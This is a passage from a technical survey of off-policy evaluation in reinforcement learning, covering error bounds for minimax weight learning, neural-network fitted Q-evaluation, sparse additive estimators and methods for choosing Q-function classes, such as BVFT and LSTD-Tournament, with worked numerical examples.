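Li and Jiang show that without this ordering, the estimate can be wrong even when the data match the true transition probabilities. For example, state A has reward 0 and moves to A or B with equal probability, B always returns to itself with reward 1, and γ = 1/2. Starting from A, J is 2/3. The data are two transitions from A to A, two from A to B and one from B to B. Suppose minimax weight learning, which chooses all its weights together, could give each record a separate weight. The weights with zero loss and the smallest second moment are 1.07 for each A-to-A record, 0.71 for each A-to-B record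 and 1.43 for the B-to-B record. Under these weights, the estimated probability of moving from A to B is 40%, and the estimate of J is 0.57. Equal weights on the four records from A would give exactly 2/3, but this weighting has a slightly larger second moment.

Minimax weight learning therefore needs a restricted class of weight functions. A similar proof can remove the complexity of F from its bound, but the bound still depends on the complexity of the weight class.

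### Coverage computed from the data

The second moment ⟨wₕ²⟩ has the same role as the coverage coefficient C. When the weights average 1, n/⟨wₕ²⟩ is the effective sample size. An analyst can calculate the second moments and the matching losses, so the whole bound is computable if F contains Q.

A bound stated in advance must replace the learned weights with their population counterparts wₕ*, which solve the same matching problem with unlimited data. Li and Jiang obtain a leading term of order

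H √(log(H/δ) / n) · Σ √E[(wₕ*)²],

plus a remainder of order 1/n. The remainder comes from the difference between the learned and population weights, multiplied by the noise. Controlling that difference takes uniform concentration over the linear span of F (all weighted sums of its members), so covering numbers return in the remainder and in the minimum sample size.

The span can be much more complex than F, since a million candidate functions have log|F| ≈ 14 but can span up to a million dimensions. The theorem also assumes that |f(s, a)| ≤ √κ ‖f‖_μ for every f in the span, where μ is the data distribution at that step. The constant κ must be at least the dimension of the span, because the largest f(s, a)² among functions in the span with ‖f‖_μ = 1, averaged over (s, a) drawn from μ, equals that dimension. With 20 dimensions, κ = 20, H = 10 and a Bellman-complete class, the theorem requires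 at least about 4.8 million trajectories, ignoring constants. The computable bound has no minimum sample size.

Under completeness, wₕ* is the projection of the true density ratio onto the span, so its second moment is no larger than the ratio's. Without completeness, this second moment extends the feature-dynamics coverage of Amortila and colleagues to nonlinear classes.

### When the class misses Q

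The identity in step 2 holds for any F. For any f in F, Δₕ(Q) = Δₕ(f) + Δₕ(Q − f), so misspecification adds to the bound, at each step,

min over f in F of |⟨wₕ v(sₕ, aₕ)⟩ − ⟨wₕ₋₁ v(sₕ, π)⟩|, with v = Q − f.

The noise bound keeps its form because eₕ involves only the true Q.

If some f is within η of Q everywhere, the extra term is at most η(⟨|wₕ|⟩ + ⟨|wₕ₋₁|⟩). For non-negative weights that average 1, this is 2η per step and 2Hη in total. Weights with the smallest second moment can be negative, however, and the general bound is then

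η(√⟨wₕ²⟩ + √⟨wₕ₋₁²⟩).

Large weights can therefore amplify misspecification as well as noise, and the approximation factor depends on the sample. As in Bellman residual minimisation, f must be close to Q at more than the recorded pairs; here, it must also be close at the actions the target policy would take.

Good weights can make the term small even when η is not. If wₕ and wₕ₋₁ are the true density ratios, both averages have the same expected value, which is the mean of v under the target policy at step h, so their difference vanishes as n grows. As in the doubly robust formula, an error in the weights multiplies an error in the Q-function.

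A one-decision example shows the trade-off in choosing F. Of 10,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half severely ill. The target policy always gives treatment B, whose mean outcome is 0.6 in mild cases and 0.5 in severe ones, so J = 0.55. Doctors gave B to 2,000 mild patients but 20 severe ones. The table compares classes that differ in the values they allow for B in the two groups, with δ = 0.05.

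| Values allowed for B | Second moment | Statistical part | Matching loss | Misspecification term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal in both groups | 4.95 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.144 |
| at most 0.2 apart | 4.95 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.193 |
| any | 126 | 0.362 | 0 | 0 | 0.362 |

The smallest class ignores severity and gives every patient on B a weight of 4.95. The largest class must match each group separately, so each of the 20 severe patients on B gets a weight of 250, and the effective sample size is 79. The largest class has no bias, but its bound is 2.5 times as large as the smallest class's. With 100 times as many patients in the same proportions, the bound is 0.059 for the smallest class and 0.036 for the largest.

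The middle row keeps the equal weights and accepts some matching loss, which the theorem allows because it holds for any weights that do not depend on later data. Requiring zero loss would bring back the weight of 250, because Δₕ is linear in f. Zero loss on a class therefore means zero loss on its whole span, and the middle and largest classes have the same span. Limiting the range of the functions helps only if the analyst accepts some matching loss in exchange for smaller weights.

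The middle class contains Q, so its bound is fully computable. The misspecification term in the top row depends on the unknown Q, but an analyst who knew only that the two values differ by at most 0.2 could bound that term by 0.098, the matching loss in the middle row.

If no severe patient had received B, no weights could match the largest class. The matching loss would be 0.5, and the estimate would be about 0.3 because severe patients would contribute nothing.

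### Weights that grow from step to step

Choosing the smallest weights at one step can lead to much larger weights at later steps. Li and Jiang construct a problem with three equally common types of patient, two features and no rewards. At step 1, the exactly matching weights with the smallest second moment have a second moment of 1.3, while another exactly matching set has 9. By step 10, the second moment is about 72,000 if the method continues from the first set and 1 if it continues from the second. Starting from the first set, the misspecification bound at step 10 alone is about 400η.

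In a similar problem, changing the target policy's action probabilities by 0.0002 at the first step changes the weights at step 20 by 0.44 in root mean square. Bellman completeness rules out both effects, because it ensures that two sets of weights that match the same averages at one step also produce the same targets at the next.

The bound for Q-MMR also holds on problems where every estimator needs an exponentially large sample. With fewer data on these problems, the weights or the matching loss must be large, since otherwise the estimate would be accurate. Removing log|F| from the bound could not reduce the required sample size, because the construction of Jia and colleagues uses a class of only two functions.

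In the merged-group example with H = 20, if the class can represent membership of the group, weights that match the group's apparent 9% share using one record in a million have a second moment of at least 0.09²/10⁻⁶, or about 8,000. If the sample contains no record from the group, the matching loss is at least about 0.09. In the linear problem of Wang and colleagues, the second moment at the last level equals the product of the C_h, about 2.1 million.

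An analyst would know from these numbers that the estimate was unreliable, but could not detect misspecification the same way. In the top row of the table, the matching loss is zero and the weights are moderate, yet the estimate is off by 0.049 on average.

### Requirements on data and computation

The noise argument requires patients to be independent. Like the single-direction bound for linear regression, it fails if doctors chose later treatments in response to earlier patients' outcomes.

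Using a separate batch of transitions for each step would also work, but reusing one batch at every step would not, because the weights could depend on the noise they multiply. The same difficulty arises in discounted problems with no last step. Li and Jiang suggest a union bound over the span of F as a possible solution, but it would make the leading term depend on the complexity of the class.

The matching loss is a convex function of the weights for any F. For linear classes, minimising it amounts to a regression, and the estimate equals that of linear fitted Q-evaluation when the feature covariances are invertible. For general classes, Li and Jiang propose an iterative search under a limit on the second moment. Each round finds the function with the largest mismatch and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the final weights are their average over all rounds.

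The bound remains valid when the weights are suboptimal. If the search misses the worst function, however, the reported matching loss is too small, and the true error may exceed the computed bound. With a neural network, this search is nonconvex, so a computed value of Lₕ comes with no guarantee. Li and Jiang report no experiments, which leaves open how large the weights and matching losses would be on real records.

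## Neural networks and other classes that grow with the data

An analyst with more data can use a larger class, so misspecification is partly a choice. A larger class has a smaller approximation error but a larger complexity term. From here on, α is the smoothness of a function, not an approximation factor.

### Balancing approximation and complexity

Consider one regression whose target depends on D variables, each between 0 and 1. The target has smoothness α if, roughly, it has α bounded derivatives. Divide the unit cube into N equal cells and fit a separate polynomial in each. The cells have side N^(−1/D), so by Taylor's theorem the best fit is within a multiple of N^(−α/D) of the target. The fit has on the order of N parameters, so the log covering number is also of order N, up to logarithms. With the fast rate for least squares, the squared error is of order

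N^(−2α/D) + N/n.

The two terms are equal when N = n^(D/(2α + D)), and the error is then of order

n^(−α/(2α + D)).

No method can achieve a better worst-case rate for these functions. Reaching an accuracy of ε therefore takes about (1/ε)^(2 + D/α) records. The table lists this number for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Smoothness α | D = 4 | D = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10¹⁹ |
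| 2 | 10,000 | 32 billion |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.8 million |

The steroid study has 17 patient variables and at most 21,490 patient-days. At α = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with four variables and about 1,400 times as much with 17.

Fitted Q-evaluation runs one such regression per step, with Tf as the target. Enlarging a class can raise its inherent Bellman error, so growing the class helps only if the functions Tf stay within a set that the class approximates more closely as it grows.

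### Smooth Bellman images in place of completeness

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks*, make this an assumption. They require T to map every network in the class to a function, not necessarily a network, of smoothness α whose norm is below a fixed limit. They measure smoothness in a Besov norm, which tolerates some local irregularity. The resulting functions all lie in one set of smooth functions, so a network class that approximates this set to within ε has an inherent Bellman error of at most ε. Completeness then fails at every network size, but by an amount that shrinks to zero as the networks grow.

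The assumption is plausible when transitions are random. If the expected reward and the distribution of the next state change smoothly with (s, a), then Tf is smooth even when f is not, because Tf(s, a) depends on (s, a) only through those two quantities. Deterministic transitions don't average f over next states, so Tf can inherit the kinks and steep slopes of f. The assumption also excludes problems like the planted-subset construction, where the image of the wrong candidate jumps between two values.

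### Intrinsic and ambient dimension

Ji and colleagues study problems with H steps, no discount and rewards in [0, 1]. Each step has its own n independent transitions. The state-action pairs are vectors of D numbers, but they lie on a smooth surface of much lower dimension D₀, called the intrinsic dimension. In one of their examples, a simulated walking robot, a program draws images of 200 × 300 pixels from only 24 numbers. For convolutional networks of a suitable size, the expected absolute error in J is at most

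c H² κ n^(−α/(2α + D₀)) (log n)^(5/2),

where κ measures coverage. The factor H² comes from adding up H regression errors, each of order H.

The approximation argument covers the surface with small patches, flattens each patch onto a cube of dimension D₀, approximates the target there with splines (smooth piecewise polynomials), and builds a network that computes the splines. With N splines, the error is of order N^(−α/D₀), so D₀ replaces D in the balance.

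Ji and colleagues bound the complexity term by laying a grid over the network's weights. If changing every weight by at most η changes the output by at most Λη, a grid of spacing δ/Λ gives a net of accuracy δ. The log of the net's size is the number of weights times a factor logarithmic in Λ/δ and the range of the weights. Because Λ can grow exponentially with depth, the proof keeps the convolutional weights small. It allows very large weights in the last layer, which add little to the bound because their range enters only through a logarithm. The log covering number is then of order ND³, up to logarithmic factors.

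The ambient dimension D therefore no longer appears in the exponent of n, but it still appears in the constant. Balancing N^(−2α/D₀) against ND³/n gives an error of order (D³/n)^(α/(2α + D₀)). For an image of 18,000 numbers, D³ is about 5.8 trillion, and the bound is uninformative for any smaller n. The corresponding result for fully connected networks depends less on D, since it adds √(D/n) to the rate for dimension D₀. With α = 2 and D₀ = 4, this extra term still dominates until n exceeds D², or 324 million.

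Even without these factors, the slower rate greatly increases the data needed over several steps. For accuracy ε in J, the required n is of order (H²κ/ε)^(2 + D₀/α). With H = 10, κ = 2, α = 2, D₀ = 4 and ε = 1, this is 1.6 billion transitions per step, whereas a rate of n^(−1/2) would require 40,000. The theorem also requires fresh data at every step. An earlier analysis of deep networks, which reused the data, had 2 + 2D/α in the exponent instead of 2 + D/α, and Ji and colleagues leave open how to keep their rate when data are reused.

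Low intrinsic dimension is a strong assumption outside simulations. If each of a patient's 17 measurements has its own independent error, the recorded vectors fill all 17 dimensions, even when only a few underlying quantities determine the patient's condition.

### A restricted coverage measure

The factor κ is the average over steps of √C, where C is the largest value of

(E_target[f])² / E_data[f²]

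over all sums f of a smooth function and a network. Ji and colleagues call C − 1 a restricted chi-square divergence. For a linear class, the same maximum would be the mean-feature coefficient mᵀΣ⁻¹m.

C can be far smaller than the maximum density ratio. For two normal distributions with unit variance and means one unit apart, the maximum density ratio is infinite but C is at most 2.7. Restricting f to smooth functions does not reduce C, because multiplying f by a constant leaves the ratio that defines C unchanged, and smooth functions can approximate any square-integrable function arbitrarily closely. The maximum over all smooth functions is therefore the second moment of the density ratio. For normal distributions over 17 variables, with unit variances and means that differ by 0.5 in each variable, this second moment is 70.

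### Experiments with images

The experiments use CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with H = 100 and images as states. Each high-resolution image contains 18,000 numbers and each low-resolution image 4,500. The true value of the target policy is about 65.2. One dataset comes from the target policy, and the other from a mixture with 80% weight on the target policy and 20% on random actions.

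| Transitions per step | Target policy, high | Target policy, low | Mixture, high | Mixture, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 64.6 ± 2.0 | 63.5 ± 1.9 | 60.4 ± 2.8 | 60.0 ± 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 66.0 ± 1.3 | 66.5 ± 1.7 | 67.0 ± 1.8 | 68.0 ± 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 65.1 ± 1.0 | 65.1 ± 1.2 | 65.0 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 2.0 |

Resolution makes little difference, as one would expect if the intrinsic dimension matters most. But the experiments are only a loose test of the theorem. The theorem's network has on the order of D layers and channels and grows with n, whereas the experiments use a fixed-size network with three convolutional layers and at most 32 channels. CartPole also violates the smoothness assumption, because the reward drops from 1 to 0 once the pole falls too far. With four times as much data, the spread falls to between 50% and 63% of its original value. A rate of n^(−1/2) would give 50%, and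 n^(−1/4), the theorem's rate for α = 2 and D₀ = 4, would give 71%.

To keep the transitions independent, Ji and colleagues used only one from each simulated episode, so the last row required two million episodes. For the target-policy columns, averaging the total reward of 20,000 complete episodes would have given a standard error of at most 0.35.

### Differentiable classes of fixed size

A network of fixed size is closer to the setting of *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The function class there is Bellman-complete and has a fixed number p of parameters θ, and its functions are three times differentiable in θ. The data are n independent episodes of H steps.

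Near the true parameter θ*, a differentiable function f_θ is almost linear in θ. With enough data, the class therefore behaves like a linear class whose features are the p partial derivatives of f at θ*. At each least-squares fit the gradient of the loss is zero, and the proof linearises these equations for all H regressions together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leading term of the error in J is

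√(2σ² log(6/δ) / n),

where σ² is the limiting variance of √n times the error. No log covering number appears in this term. A matching Cramér–Rao bound shows that no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

A second version of the bound replaces σ with a restricted chi-square measure over the linearised class. The restriction does help here, because that class has only p dimensions. Suppose doctors give a low or a high dose equally often, the target policy always gives the high dose, and the model predicts a mean outcome of θ for the low dose and θ² for the high one. If θ* = 0.5, both derivatives equal 1, so records of the two doses are equally informative about θ. The restricted coefficient is then 1, while the maximum density ratio is 2.

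The remainder of order 1/n contains a number B(δ) that bounds √n times the distance from the estimated parameters to θ*. Zhang and colleagues note that B(δ) cannot be characterised exactly without more specific assumptions on the class. Their theorem also requires n ≥ B(δ/3)², so it gives the form of the error but no numerical guarantee at a given sample size.

If the model is wrong, the estimate can still converge at the rate n^(−1/2), but to the wrong value. Suppose both doses in the example have a true mean outcome of 0.5. With unlimited data, least squares then solves 2θ³ = 0.5, which gives θ = 0.63 and an estimate of 0.40 for J instead of 0.5. If outcomes are either 0 or 1, a nominal 95% interval based on the correct large-sample variance contains the true value about 61% of the time with 100 patients and almost never with 10,000.

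The variance formula also changes, because the derivative of the least-squares equation contains the average of (f − Q) times the second derivative of f. This term is zero if f = Q, but in the example it is not, and omitting it understates the standard error by about 8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when completeness fails, their analysis can still handle the statistical error, while older results on approximate value iteration cover the approximation error. The statistical part would need the extra term. They also build confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on resampled episodes, but this measures only variation around the limit and cannot detect an error in the limit itself.

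### Many variables, few of them relevant

Assuming a simpler structure for Q also avoids the exponent D/α. In *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) assume that, for each action, Q is a constant plus a sum of smooth functions of single state variables, and that only k of the D variables matter. They do not assume Bellman completeness.

The method approximates each one-variable function with L splines of order m ≥ 3, so the total approximation error is at most a constant times k·L^(−m). There can be more spline coefficients than records, so the LSTD moment equations can have many solutions. The estimator allows a small violation of each group of equations and picks the solution that minimizes the sum of the lengths of the variables' coefficient vectors. This favours solutions in which most variables have no effect.

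Let n be the total number of transitions. For a deterministic target policy and a starting distribution with bounded density, the error in J is at most of order

k √L · log(max(n, D)) / √n.

Zhao and colleagues let L grow like n^(1/(2m − 1)), slightly faster than an exact balance requires, so the approximation error becomes negligible. At m = 3, the error shrinks like n^(−0.4), up to logarithms. Halving the error takes about six times as much data for any D. For a general function of smoothness 3 in 80 variables, halving the regression error would take about 400 million times as much data.

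The number of relevant variables, k, matters much more than D. The bound is proportional to k. At m = 3, the theory also requires k to grow more slowly than n^(1/10), and even at that limiting rate, doubling k requires about a thousand times as much data. The remaining variables may have small effects, but the combined size of those effects must shrink like n^(−0.4) to preserve the rate.

The coverage condition is stronger than LSTD's requirement that its matrix be invertible. For every relevant direction f in the spline class, the mean square of f in the data must exceed γ² times the mean square of Pf, the expected value of f at the next step, by a fixed margin. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, the condition fails once γ exceeds 0.79, although LSTD still finds Q at γ = 0.9.

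### A few long trajectories

The bound depends on the total number of transitions, so a few long trajectories can substitute for many short ones. The noise in the Bellman equation for the true Q has mean zero given the past, so its average concentrates even within one trajectory. The matrix in the moment equations also requires exponential mixing, meaning that the dependence between states t steps apart shrinks like ρᵗ for some ρ below 1. The proof divides each trajectory into blocks of length log(max(n, D))/|log ρ|, long enough to be nearly independent. With 10,000 transitions and ρ = 0.9, each block has 87 steps, giving about 115 blocks.

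The sufficient condition for Lasso-FQE, an earlier sparse method, requires a minimum number of trajectories for each confidence level, however long the trajectories are. In Zhao and colleagues' result, both the error and the failure probability can go to zero with a fixed number of trajectories, as long as the trajectories grow longer. But longer trajectories do not make up for missing coverage. If doctors never give a treatment to some kind of patient, watching the same doctors for longer does not help. Analysts also cannot lengthen hospital stays to get more data.

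The experiments compare this estimator with Lasso-FQE and with SAVE, a spline method that does not exploit sparsity. In a simulated linear system with 100 state variables, 20 to 50 trajectories and 20 to 40 steps, the new estimator had a small bias throughout. Lasso-FQE was substantially biased on short trajectories, and SAVE occasionally produced extreme estimates. In a version of CartPole with four real variables and 76 noise variables, SAVE's root-mean-square error reached 358 in one setting, compared with a true value of 33.5.

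The new estimator gave stable results in CartPole even though the true Q-function there is not additive. The theorem does not cover this case, because adding more splines does not let an additive class represent interactions. If Q = x₁x₂ and both variables are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the best additive fit has a root-mean-square error of 1/12, or about 0.083, at every L.

### Imperfect training and fixed networks

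The theorems on fitted Q-evaluation apply to a function that minimises the empirical loss, or is at least the unique solution of its gradient equations. Training a neural network guarantees neither. If training stops with the average squared loss τ above its minimum, the earlier argument for one regression gives an extra error of up to √τ, which propagates just like the inherent Bellman error. With γ = 0.9 and C = 4, an excess loss of 0.0001 can add 0.2 to the bound on the error in J. The analyst usually cannot measure τ, because the smallest achievable loss is unknown.

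Non-unique parameters are a problem for the linearisation in particular. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so several parameter vectors can represent the same Q. Restricting the parameters can remove these duplicates. But if the network has more units than it needs, whole curves of parameter vectors can give the same function, and the matrix inverted in the variance formula is singular.

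Bounds based on the number of weights are also of little use for networks with more weights than records. The high-resolution CartPole network has about 40,000 convolutional weights, twice the largest number of transitions per step. A useful bound for such a network would have to depend on the functions that training reaches, which may form a much smaller class.

A network of fixed size has an approximation error that more data cannot remove. In the cell example with D = 4 and α = 2, keeping N at 100 leaves an error of order 0.1 in each regression. If the inherent Bellman error is 0.1, the bound on the bias in J is 2 when γ = 0.9 and C = 4. For the approximation error to vanish, N must grow with the sample size at a rate that depends on α. The analyst does not know α and would have to use the data to choose N.

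## Choosing a Q-function class from the data

An analyst who does not know how smooth Q is can fit several classes on one part of the records and use the rest, the validation records, to choose among the fitted functions f₁, …, f_m. The validation records are not used in fitting, so the candidates can be treated as fixed functions, and a union bound over them adds only a log m term. Deciding what to compute on the validation records is the hard part.

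### What held-out records reveal

If γ = 0, held-out mean squared error ranks the candidates correctly but does not separate misspecification error from noise.

If γ > 0, importance sampling on held-out trajectories would restore what Jiang and Xie call an exact parallel with supervised learning, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. The naive squared loss on held-out transitions cannot replace it because of the double-sampling problem.

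No other statistic can determine misspecification error in general. In the planted-subset problem, the class containing only f₁ has zero misspecification error in family 1 and a large error in family 2. A dataset too small to distinguish the families therefore cannot show whether the error is zero or large.

An analyst can still estimate the average of h(f − Tf) under μ for any fixed test function h. The analyst can also compare several regressions on the same target, because the noise in the target cancels in the comparison. Selection methods build their scores from these averages and comparisons.

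### Comparing regressions on the same targets

In *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, Miyaguchi (2022) treats each configuration of fitted Q-evaluation (a function class, a penalty, a number of trees) as a rule X that turns a function f into an approximation Xf of Tf. The main method, regret minimisation, runs fitted Q-evaluation with each of the m configurations. At every round, it computes the gap between the configuration's error in predicting the held-out targets and the lowest error that any of the m configurations achieves on those targets. Each configuration's score is a discounted sum of the square roots of its gaps.

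For H rounds and values in [0, V], the error in J for the selected configuration is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

3V√C · min ‖X − T‖ + c V²√C · (log(Hm/δ) / n)^(1/4).

Here C is the largest second moment of the density ratio at any step, c is a constant, and ‖X − T‖ is the largest root-mean-square distance between Xf and Tf over all functions f with values in [0, V]. With V = 10, C = 4 and a best configuration within 0.01 of T, the first term is 0.6, whereas the direct bound for a single class with an inherent Bellman error of 0.01 was 0.2.

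If no configuration is correct, the first term remains however large the sample is. The first term is also more demanding than the inherent Bellman error, which covers only targets that come from members of F. Going from 8 to 800 configurations raises the second term by only 11% when H = 50 and δ = 0.05. The fourth root affects the second term far more. With 8 configurations and a million transitions, that term is 11 before multiplying by the constant, on a scale that runs to 10.

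A variant for discounted problems scores a single final function f by its squared error on the targets computed from f, minus the smallest squared error that any configuration achieves on the same targets. This is the corrected loss used in Bellman residual minimisation, with the m regressions as the second function class.

Miyaguchi also analyses a kernel loss, which multiplies the one-sample Bellman errors of two records and gives more weight to pairs with similar states and actions. It is less sensitive to poor candidates than regret minimisation, but more sensitive to distribution mismatch. With a Gaussian kernel, the coverage factor is infinite if the density ratio has a jump. The analyst must also choose the kernel.

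The experiment used 480 transitions from a random policy in a simulated inventory problem. The eight candidates were boosted ensembles of 1 to 128 regression trees. Regret minimisation had smaller errors than most of the six kernels tried, especially with a horizon of 30 steps rather than 10 and for target policies close to an expert's.

### Pairwise comparison through a partition

*Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) introduced BVFT, a tournament that does not depend on how the analyst obtained the candidate Q-functions. The original version selects the Q-function of the best policy, and later work extended it to policy evaluation. For each pair of candidates f and g, BVFT puts two state-action pairs in the same group if f takes the same value on both and so does g. It then averages f's targets within each group. The score of f is the largest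 root-mean-square distance, over all g, between f and these group averages.

When g = Q, both f and Q are constant within groups. On such functions, applying T and then averaging is a contraction, so Q is its only fixed point. If f has a score of zero, it is also a fixed point, so f = Q wherever there are data. Many comparisons involve two wrong functions, but these don't lead to a wrong choice, because Q passes all its comparisons and every wrong candidate is compared with Q once.

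In the alternating example with candidates f₀ = (0, 0) and Q = (1, 1), the corrected loss with F = G was zero for both candidates. BVFT puts the two states in one group and uses functions that are constant on it. These include Tf₀ = (0.1, 0.1), and f₀ gets a score of 0.1.

Real-valued candidates rarely take exactly equal values, so the method first rounds them to multiples of ε. This creates up to (V/ε)² groups, and the regression error is of order V²/(ε√n). Balancing this error against the rounding error gives ε of order V·n^(−1/4), which is also the order of the final error. For V = 10 and n = 10,000, this gives ε = 1 and up to 100 groups. If the rounding is so fine that every record has its own group, each group's average is that record's own target, and the score becomes the naive loss.

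When no candidate is correct, the bound, as Miyaguchi restates it, has the order

(√(C_B·C) / (1 − γ)) · (min over i of the largest |fᵢ − Q| + n^(−1/4) / (1 − γ)),

up to factors logarithmic in m. C_B is an additional coverage constant, and it requires more than a bounded density ratio. In the planted-subset problem, for example, f₁ and f₂ both have a score of zero. The best candidate must also be close to Q everywhere, not just on average. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the computing cost as of order m²n.

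### A tournament based on the moment equation

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, replace the partition with two linear features, the candidates f and g themselves. If one of them is Q, then Q is linear in these features and satisfies the moment equation of LSTD. The resulting score of f is

max over candidates g of |average of g(s, a) · (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))|.

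This method, called LSTD-Tournament, needs no rounding and no extra function class. If one candidate equals Q, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in J is at most

(24V³/σ) · √(log(8m/δ) / n),

where σ is the smallest singular value of the 2 × 2 LSTD matrix over all pairs that contain Q. An accuracy of ε takes a sample of order 1/ε² instead of BVFT's 1/ε⁴. The constants are still large. With V = 10, 15 candidates, 3,200 transitions and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11.8 even if σ is as large as V².

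Because the bound depends on σ, it can grow as the candidates become more similar. In the alternating example, let the candidates be Q = (1, 1) and (1 + e, 1 − e). For small e, σ is about 0.95e², so reducing e from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound almost 100 times larger, even though choosing the wrong candidate then does a tenth of the harm. Candidates this similar are common when an analyst tries neighbouring settings of one algorithm.

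Liu and colleagues leave out the case where no candidate is correct. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, prove a bound for it. If f* is the candidate nearest to Q under the data, the selected function f̂ satisfies

‖f̂ − Q‖_μ ≤ ‖f* − Q‖_μ + (2/κ) ‖f* − Tf*‖_μ + a term of order (1/κ)√(log(m/δ)/n),

with κ = σ/(2V²) and σ now taken over pairs that contain f*. If f* is within η of Q everywhere, γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the first two terms are at most 39η.

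The tournament can do much better than this. In the alternating example, neither of the candidates f₀ = (0, 0) and q = (1.06, 0.94) is Q. Minimising the Bellman error selects f₀, the worse of the two. LSTD-Tournament selects q, which has a score of 0.007, over f₀, which has a score of 0.1. The score for q is lower because its positive and negative Bellman errors nearly cancel when multiplied by q.

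Van der Laan and colleagues also propose a different test function, the difference h = f − g. When g = Q, this test measures f's own error, since

E_μ[(f − Q)(f − Tf)] = E_μ[(f − Q)((f − Q) − γP(f − Q))].

This guarantee requires the absolute value of the right-hand expression, with f* in place of Q, to be at least κ times the mean square of f − f*. For data from the target policy, κ = 1 − γ always satisfies this requirement. In the example with two similar candidates, the ratio of these two quantities is 1.9 for every e, so the similarity causes no problem.

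The method subtracts a quarter of |average of h(h − γh′)| from each test result, where h′ is the value of h at the next state, averaged over the target policy's actions. This penalty prevents poor comparators from inflating the best candidate's score. Van der Laan and colleagues construct four-state problems in which, without the penalty, the selected function is worse than the best one by any chosen factor. With the penalty and target-policy data, the factor on the best candidate's error is at most 1 + 2√((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)), or 9.7 at γ = 0.9. For data from another policy, weighting the averages by the exact density ratio gives a factor of 13.3 under the occupancy. Estimating the ratio adds further error.

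### Experiments on a simulated robot

Selection methods are hard to test with fitted candidates because the experimenter cannot control the candidates' quality. Liu and colleagues instead create candidates by changing the simulator for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Gravity ranges from −51 to −9 across one set of 15 environments, and the random force on the robot ranges from 10 to 100 across another. The target policy's Q-function in each environment is one candidate. The selection scores use its values only at the recorded states and their successors, so 128 simulated runs from each of these points are enough to estimate them.

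In each set, three of the environments each serve in turn as the true one, with ten target policies and 3,200 recorded transitions. One candidate is therefore always correct, up to simulation noise. The behaviour policy follows one of the target policies 70% of the time and otherwise adds random noise to that policy's action. A second group of datasets comes from policies with deliberately poor coverage.

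LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method in the main experiments. Some other methods beat it in particular environments but failed badly when the true environment changed. BVFT mostly matched the naive squared loss, which suggests that 3,200 transitions were too few for a useful partition. Under poor coverage, no method did well consistently, and LSTD-Tournament was worse than random selection in one environment.

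Van der Laan and colleagues reran the selection on the released data with new random resamples. The table gives the mean absolute error in J, in units of return. "Scaled" means the tournament also uses differences between candidates as tests and divides each result by the test function's standard deviation, as in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues.

| Setting | Naive squared loss | LSTD-Tournament, scaled | LSTD-Tournament, unscaled | Penalised differences |
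|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 candidates, main data | 6.75 | 3.09 | 2.46 | 1.78 |
| 15 candidates, poor coverage | 12.02 | 8.04 | 6.50 | 5.26 |
| 5 candidates | 2.56 | 1.36 | 1.89 | 1.25 |

On the main data, the 95% interval for the advantage of penalised differences over the unscaled tournament is 0.21 to 1.15. Under poor coverage, the interval includes zero.

Scaling carries a risk that these averages do not show. Van der Laan and colleagues construct a one-step problem in which the better candidate varies noticeably only on a rare state. A sample of 10,000 records almost certainly misses that state, so the estimated standard deviation is nearly zero and the scaled score becomes huge. As a result, the method has a more than 99.9% chance of selecting a function with an error of 1.1 over one with an error of 0.000000005.

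Liu and colleagues also varied the candidate set. With three candidates, selection was hardest when they differed moderately, because very similar candidates give nearly the same J and very different ones are easy to tell apart. To study misspecification, they fixed the true noise level at 10 and shifted the noise levels of five candidates away from it, until they ranged from 74 to 100. All methods' errors increased similarly, so none stood out as robust. In a third test, they mixed data from the target policy with data from a policy that offered very little coverage. Most methods became less accurate as the target policy's share fell, in line with the role of coverage in the bounds.

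If the candidates are whole simulators, each can also supply a guess at Tf, computed by taking one step in that simulator and continuing in another. When one simulator is correct, the resulting m functions include Tf, so they provide the second class that Bellman residual minimisation needs. Liu and colleagues expected selectors that use this information to do best, but LSTD-Tournament was generally more accurate.

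A harder test used 60 neural-network fits for each of 220 combinations of robot, dataset and target policy. The penalised method and both versions of LSTD-Tournament had mean errors of 0.59 to 0.60 times the range of true policy values, compared with 0.73 for the naive loss. Errors this large may come from poor selection or from the lack of a good candidate, and the averages do not distinguish between these causes.

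### Learning features that are nearly complete

Instead of choosing among finished fits, an analyst can search for features with a small inherent Bellman error. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, first bound the error of linear fitted Q-evaluation with given features. After K rounds, and for all starting distributions at once, the error in J is at most

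γ^(K/2)/(1 − γ) + 4√C·B/(1 − γ)² + 480 (1 + W) p log n √(C′ log(10/δ)/n) / (1 − γ)².

B is the inherent Bellman error of the linear class with parameters of length at most W, and C is the maximum density ratio. C′ is the largest ratio, over feature directions, of the mean square under the target policy to the mean square in the data. With C = 4, γ = 0.9 and B = 0.01, the middle term is 8, whereas the direct argument for fitted Q-evaluation gives 0.2. If B = 0, the bound does not depend on the density ratio, which may be infinite.

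To search for such features, Chang and colleagues replace the worst case over all linear functions with a prediction problem. If the feature covariance is invertible, completeness implies that there are a matrix M and a vector ρ with

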